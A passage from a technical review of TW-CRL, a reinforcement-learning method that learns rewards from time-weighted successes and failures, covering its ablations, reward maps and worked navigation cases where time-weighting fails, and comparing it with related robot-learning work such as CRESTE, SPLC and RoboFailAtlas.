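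The network also needs the current goal's location as an input. If its input were only the ball's position, it would average the labels from attempts with different goals, and a cell that was the goal in one attempt in 13 would get little reward. The simulator's observations include both the goal's coordinates and the ball's position, so the state that TW-CRL scores presumably does too.

TD3, which uses no demonstrations, scored about the same with 13 possible goal cells as with three, and it beat all six baselines in both settings. GAIL, AIRL and MaxEnt reward an agent for resembling demonstrations that all end in one cell, but most of the new goals are in other cells. Their drop in score may reflect misleading demonstrations more than TW-CRL's strength. TW-CRL still beat TD3 by 72 points with three cells and by 53 with 13, and the second lead is 2.8 times its standard error.

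The returns in different columns aren't strictly comparable, because a goal near the start allows a higher return than a distant one. MERIT did better with three or 13 goal cells than with one, and ICRL did better with 13 than with three, contrary to the paper's statement that every method did worse as the range of goals widened.

### Removing the time weights or the failures

The most direct evidence for time-weighting comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to measure its effect. Li and colleagues replaced the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1. In both trap mazes, the version with time weights learned faster and reached a higher return. The difference was larger in TrapMaze-v2, where the time-weighted version also clearly beat plain TD3.

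These results appear only as curves, without final numbers. According to an appendix, the plots cover a limited range of training to show the differences in trend, and the ends of the curves don't match the converged returns in the tables. A method that is ahead at the end of a shortened plot has learned faster, but the others might still catch up.

Even if the advantage lasts, the comparison doesn't show that the curve's shape matters. Only the last few states get a sizeable weight, so labelling just the last four with plain +1 or −1 would give almost the same training data without an absorbing Markov chain or an exponential. The ablation doesn't test this simpler rule, which is similar to how Biza and colleagues took their negative examples from the last part of each failed attempt.

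A second ablation compared TW-CRL trained on successes alone, on failures alone and on both. Using both gave the fastest learning and the highest return in the two trap mazes. With only one kind, learning was slower and performance "slightly lower", in the paper's words, but still better than TD3's. The differences were again larger in TrapMaze-v2.

Elimination may explain why learning from failures alone works, even though no label marks the goal. Each failed attempt lowers the reward of the place where it ended, which encourages the agent to try somewhere else next time. An attempt that ends at the goal isn't a failure and adds no penalty, so the goal is the only place where the agent can settle.

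Performance is only "slightly lower" without failures, so learning from failure, the method's main selling point, adds only a modest benefit. Within the plotted range, successes with time weights account for most of the performance, even in mazes built around traps. These successes include new ones from the agent's own attempts, so this version still gets more information than GAIL does from a fixed set of demonstrations.

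### The reward maps

*TW-CRL* also shows the learned rewards as coloured maps of TrapMaze-v1 at three stages of training. GAIL, AIRL and MaxEnt give high rewards only to places on the demonstrated path and don't mark the traps. SASR marks the traps and gives its highest rewards to places that successful attempts visit often. TW-CRL marks both the traps and the goal.

Each map has its own colour scale, so colours can't be compared between maps. Only differences within a map matter. For example, AIRL's second map is negative everywhere, from −26.5 to −3, but this isn't a problem when attempts have a fixed length.

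The SASR maps suggest why TW-CRL's scales extend so far beyond its published labels. SASR's scales stop at 0.6, exactly the weight that the experiments gave to SASR's bonus, so those maps seem to show the reward as the agent received it. If TW-CRL's maps do too, the labels in training were dozens of times larger than the published formula allows. The larger scale wouldn't change the best policy, but it would affect how TD3's networks learn, so anyone who reimplemented the method from the formula alone could get different results.

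The group's summary says the maps allow for several alternative paths to the goal. This is hard to explain with the published weights, which are almost zero along the way to the goal. A corridor cell gets a label far from zero only from an attempt that is still there in its last few steps, and nearly all such attempts are failures. So a route can stand out on the map only because its surroundings have lower rewards, or because the network spreads the goal's high reward to nearby positions.

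### The shortcut

The paper's main example of exploration is the gap in TrapMaze-v1's wall. No demonstration goes through it, but *TW-CRL* reports that the learned reward lets the agent explore it and other paths the expert never took.

The mechanism is plausible because GAIL's reward is high all along the demonstrated path, so an agent that leaves the path immediately loses reward. TW-CRL's reward is close to zero along the path and positive at the goal, so an agent loses little by leaving the path and collects the goal reward for more steps if it arrives sooner. Constant labels would discourage the shortcut more, because the gap would get a label of −1 if an early failed attempt passed through it.

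The scores give some indirect evidence about which methods' agents used the gap. An agent that always took the main path in TrapMaze-v1 should score about the same in TrapMaze-v2, which has no gap, if the two mazes are otherwise alike. TW-CRL scored 52 points lower in TrapMaze-v2, which fits the idea that its agents were using the gap. But AIRL's score fell by 111 points and SASR's by 133, and GAIL, MaxEnt and ICRL also did worse, while only MERIT improved.

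These losses are hard to reconcile with the claim that the baselines keep agents on the expert's route. Either the baselines' agents also found the shortcut, or TrapMaze-v2 is harder for some other reason. If it is harder for another reason, TW-CRL's own drop isn't evidence that its agents found the shortcut. Counting how often each method's trained agents go through the gap would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report this.

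## Navigation tasks on which time-weighting breaks down

In the May 2025 version of *TW-CRL*, Li and colleagues write that their method works best on tasks that unfold in order, such as navigation. They say it doesn't easily fit repetitive or back-and-forth movement, as in the simulated runners Humanoid and HalfCheetah. They also warn that performance depends heavily on the time weight and on the return threshold that separates success from failure, and that both need tuning for every new task.

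Robots don't always move through a navigation task in order, though. They double back, run out of time and share corridors with moving people. The small cases below use the later weight with $T = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$, which stays below 0.04 up to step 5 and then rises to 0.10, 0.30, 0.69, 0.98 and 1 over steps 6 to 10. The numbers in these cases follow from the formula, and nobody seems to have run TW-CRL on these exact tasks.

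### A route that doubles back

Suppose a key lies three cells left of the start, and the goal lies three cells to its right, behind a locked door. A successful agent fetches the key at step 3, passes the start again at step 6, reaches the goal at step 9 and stays there.

If the reward network's only input is the agent's position, the cell in front of the door gets a reward of 0.69 and the key's cell gets 0.003. An agent that ignores the key and waits at the door from step 2 collects 6.49, while the complete route collects 3.07. One failed attempt of this kind lowers the average for the cell in front of the door to −0.24. The complete route is then the best again, collecting 1.97 against 1.50 for waiting one cell further back, but the key's cell still has almost no reward.

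The problem disappears if the state includes whether the agent holds the key. Each cell then counts as one state on the way out and another on the way back, and each state has its own label.

MountainCar is the closest measured case. The car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to back up the opposite slope first. TW-CRL's average return was 94.2, against 94.0 for SASR. Backing up did no visible harm, probably because the state in this simulator includes the car's velocity, so rolling left and rolling right through the same spot are different states. However, all seven methods scored above 91, so the task hardly separates them.

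### Running out of time beside the goal

*TW-CRL* counts every attempt that misses the goal within the horizon as a failure. Suppose a successful agent crosses the cell next to the goal at step 5, while another agent wanders, reaches the same cell only at step 10, and times out. The success gives the cell a label of +0.03 and the timeout gives it −1, for an average of −0.48. It would take 31 such successes to outweigh the timeout. With constant labels, a single success would cancel it, so time-weighting makes the error of penalizing this cell worse.

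The damage is limited because an agent crosses the cell once and then collects the goal's reward until the end. But after two timeouts, an agent that arrives with one step to spare loses 0.66 on the cell and gains 0.62 at the goal, so it does slightly better by staying away.

One remedy is to leave timeouts out of the data. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) limits its set of failures to attempts that ended in a collision. Leaving out timeouts wouldn't work in the trap mazes, where a trapped agent also fails by running out of time.

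### A wrong turn long before the end

If a trap holds the agent in one cell, as in the trap mazes, that cell still gets the late labels no matter how early the agent falls in.

A one-way door into a long dead-end passage is harder for time-weighting. Suppose an agent goes through the door at step 4 and walks through seven cells, reaching the last at step 10. The first cell gets −0.01 and the last gets −1. The rewards for walking the whole passage sum to −3.12, but an agent that stops in the first cell gets only −0.07 by the end of the attempt. Going through the door was the fatal mistake, yet the learned reward barely penalizes it.

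If the agent does stop in the first cell, the new failure lowers that cell's average to −0.39. The penalty therefore spreads through the passage over several failed attempts. These failures matter little in a simulator but could be expensive with a real robot.

### Moving goals and moving obstacles

Suppose the goal is in cell A in half of the attempts and in cell B in the other half, and the agent reaches one of them at step 6 and stays. The cell's average label is +0.62 if the agent chose correctly and −0.62 if it didn't. A network that doesn't receive the goal's location averages the two labels, so both cells get a reward of zero. The maze tests with several goal cells probably avoided this, because the simulator's observations include the goal's coordinates.

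A moving obstacle causes the same conflict. Suppose nine agents cross a junction safely at step 5, and a tenth hits a pedestrian there and gets a label of −1. The junction's average is −0.07, whether or not anyone is standing in it. That is too low for an empty junction and far too high for an occupied one. Adding the pedestrian's position would separate the two cases, and adding the pedestrian's velocity would also help with the moments just before a collision. (IRLF's simulated robot had features for its distance from the moving obstacle.)

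The label of −1 also depends on how the program sets $T$. A collision usually ends the attempt. If that happens at step 5 while $T$ stays at 10, the collision gets a label of only −0.03. Setting $T$ to the attempt's actual length restores the −1.

Successes that end early have the same problem. In standard MountainCar, an attempt ends when the car reaches the flag. With the published $T = 999$ and $\alpha = 1$, reaching it at step 100 would be given a label of practically zero. *TW-CRL* assumes that the agent stays at the goal until the horizon, so the experiments may have extended these attempts.

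### Results outside the mazes

The table compares TW-CRL with the best of the six other methods on each task that isn't a maze. It gives average final returns over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Task | TW-CRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 94.23 ± 0.07 | SASR, 93.97 ± 0.09 |
| HumanStand (thousands) | 144.69 ± 1.05 | MERIT, 135.39 ± 3.37 |
| Ant (hundreds) | 24.26 ± 0.12 | AIRL, 18.72 ± 1.43 |
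| PandaReach | −5.98 ± 0.55 | MaxEnt, −5.97 ± 2.28 |
| PandaPush | −34.89 ± 6.58 | MERIT, −76.09 ± 14.64 |

TW-CRL's leads on Ant and HumanStand are surprising, because both tasks involve simulated bodies like those Li and colleagues named as unsuitable. The HumanStand result is easier to explain, because standing up happens once and in order, so a later state in a good attempt is usually closer to the goal. Their stated limit applies better to Humanoid, where the same body has to walk.

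Ant has a repetitive gait, but the published settings may make this harmless. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $T = 1000$, about the last 98 states of an attempt get a noticeable weight. If a stride takes 20 time steps, each phase of it occurs about five times among those states. Strides in different attempts won't line up, so the phases should end up with similar average labels. The learned reward then mostly separates the movements of good attempts from those of bad ones, and the order of events hardly matters. An ant that has flipped over may also be in something close to a real trap.

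The same reasoning would apply to HalfCheetah, so the stated limit may be stricter than the formula requires. Li and colleagues report no results for Humanoid or HalfCheetah that could settle this.

As in the mazes, TW-CRL uses information that GAIL, AIRL and MaxEnt ignore, here each attempt's return under the task's own reward. This can't be the whole explanation, since SASR also trains on the task's reward and scored only 17.6 on Ant. The threshold that separates success from failure can also give nearly identical attempts opposite labels. If it were 2,000, attempts with returns of 1,999 and 2,001 would get final labels of −1 and +1. The published tables of settings list $\alpha$ and $T$ for each task but not the threshold.

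The two robot-arm tasks differ in whether a mistake is permanent. In PandaReach, the arm only has to move its hand to a point, and a wrong movement is easy to undo. MaxEnt, which learns from successes alone, matched TW-CRL on average, although its runs varied more. (In the reaching test by Naranjo-Campos and colleagues, TW-CRL settled below the other methods.)

Outside the mazes, TW-CRL had its largest lead in PandaPush, where the arm can push the object off the table. Five of the six other methods scored between −88 and −99. If the reward is −1 for each step when the object is not at the goal, as with the simulator's sparse reward, agents with these scores hardly ever succeeded.

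To save computing time, Li and colleagues fixed the object's starting position and limited the goal to 12 places. They also pretrained the actor with behavioural cloning on ten successful demonstrations. The result fits the idea that labels from failures help most where failures are permanent. But Li and colleagues tested the method without time weights only in the two trap mazes, so these five results don't show how much time-weighting contributed.

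### Recording where the failure happened

In several of the cases above, the step number is a poor substitute for something a person could see in a recording, such as the moment when the agent took the wrong door. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, label the moment of failure directly. They collected 124,354 attempts by simulated robot arms at 85 tasks, and 85,969 of the attempts failed. For 29,500 attempts, they marked when each failure occurred, which action the robot was performing, which of 36 types of failure it was and whether the robot recovered.

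An attempt can contain both good and bad stretches if the robot recovers from a mistake. In one example, a robot loses its grip on a microwave door, tries again and opens it. TW-CRL would label every state in this attempt positive, including those during the slip. Of the 8,988 successful attempts in the annotated set, 379 contain a failure of this kind.

Zhao and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict progress, success and the failure labels from recent camera images. The reward at evaluation point $k$ is

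$$r_k = \hat A_k - \hat A_{k-1} + d_k \hat T_k - p_k^{\text{type}} - d_k\, p_k^{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\hat A_k$ is the predicted progress, $\hat T_k$ is the predicted success, and $d_k$ is 1 at the end of the attempt and 0 before it. The last two terms penalize the predicted type of failure and, at the end, the conditions left unmet. Progress can fall when the robot undoes a step, and a failure gets its penalty when it happens, however many steps remain.

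They used this reward to improve a pretrained robot policy on five simulated tasks, with 100 test scenes each. The average success rate was 50.6%, compared with 40.8% for the environment's own reward and 40.0% for a learned reward without the failure terms. The model without failure labels predicted progress slightly better, with an average error of 0.086 compared with 0.096, so the improvement probably came from the penalties rather than a better estimate of progress.

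The labels take a lot of work to produce, even though another AI model proposed them and people checked some of them and corrected the ones flagged as doubtful. On a sample, the proposed labels agreed with the human reference 82.2% of the time. All of the tasks involve manipulating objects, so it is still unknown how well such labels would work for navigation.

A navigation system can also learn from a failure by computing what the robot should have done. *DevGRU* (2026) first trains a camera-guided robot policy on collision-free data, then reproduces the collisions the policy caused and computes a collision-free path for each. Retraining on about 10,000 such samples made the policy more robust. This method needs no reward function, but it needs a planner that can find the correct path after the failure.

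### Streets, crowds and rough ground

*CRESTE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work to IRLF on a real robot. It used three hours of expert driving in parks, streets and campuses. Where the learned policy disagreed with the expert, a program generated other paths between the same two points, and a person marked the bad ones without the robot having to drive them.

Let $J^E$, $J^S$ and $J^\pi$ be the returns of the expert, the bad paths and the current policy. The reward is trained to maximise

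$$J^E - \big(\alpha J^S + (1 - \alpha) J^\pi\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the bad paths and has nothing to do with TW-CRL's $\alpha$. If the expert, the bad paths and the policy all cross a cell equally often, its reward gets a push of $1 - \alpha - (1 - \alpha) = 0$. Shared cells therefore escape blame without any time weights, and a wrong turn gets a penalty even if it comes early. The bad paths don't cancel out as training converges either, as the failures do in IRLF with shared start states. A cell that only the bad paths cross keeps losing reward until regularisation stops it.

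Zhang and colleagues tested the robot at five sites with and without the marked paths. The numbers are human interventions per 100 metres.

| Site | Without bad paths | With bad paths |
|---|---|---|
| Sherlock North (in training data) | 9.20 | 4.60 |
| Woolridge Square (in training data) | 6.12 | 0.00 |
| Sherlock South | 2.41 | 0.86 |
| Trader Joe's | 10.49 | 3.73 |
| Hemphill Park | 8.57 | 0.00 |

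The average falls by 70% at the two familiar sites and by 79% at the three new ones, although the paper's text gives 69% for the new sites. Each method had only two runs per site, but the improvement appears at all five sites. The full system needed one intervention on a separate route of about two kilometres.

The system computes its reward from observations at a single moment. Zhang and colleagues say this limits it when the robot has to recover from a dead end or negotiate with pedestrians. Both situations are also hard for TW-CRL.

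*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes each pedestrian's relative position and velocity in the state. The method learns a reward from 2,000 pairs of short segments of simulated driving through a crowd. For each pair, a program chooses the segment without a collision. If collisions don't settle the choice, the program chooses the segment that gets closer to the goal, and it adjusts the strength of the preference for time spent too close to people. The reward model also learns how much to weight each step in a segment, so the weights can depend on what happened and not only on the step number.

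They trained policies with three standard algorithms that learn from fixed data, and ran 500 tests for each.

| Algorithm | Success, hand-written reward | Success, SPLC | Collisions, hand-written reward | Collisions, SPLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 94.6% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 95.4% | 63.6% | 4.6% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 90.6% | 13.0% | 7.4% |

The benefit depends heavily on the algorithm. With IQL, SPLC prevented only four collisions in 500 tests. With CQL, the hand-written reward did so badly that almost any alternative would have beaten it, and a reward learned from human preferences reached 82.6%. Chen and colleagues don't test their method without the learned time weights, so the weights' contribution is unknown. People must also still write the rules for comparing segments, which is easier than writing a full reward but requires judgement.

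Wang and colleagues keep a hand-written reward and use failures more cautiously. Collisions help train the estimate of future reward, but the policy learns its actions only from successes. In three simulated rooms, their robot collided in 10.9% of runs, compared with 13.1% for behavioural cloning and 12.3% for the same algorithm trained on successes alone. Mixing collisions into all the training data raised the rate to 14.8%, which was worse than leaving them out. The improvement over cloning is small, with 49 collisions instead of 59 in 450 runs each, and could easily be chance.

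Most off-road systems have learned without labelled failures. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) combines IRL with a task in which the system fills in missing parts of a terrain map, and needs no human annotation. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that learns from GPS tracks of 1,130 kilometres of driving. It treats the tracks as positive examples and all other ground as unlabelled, because a place where nobody drove may still be passable. In tests on a real vehicle, its routes came within 5.5% of the distance a human driver covered.
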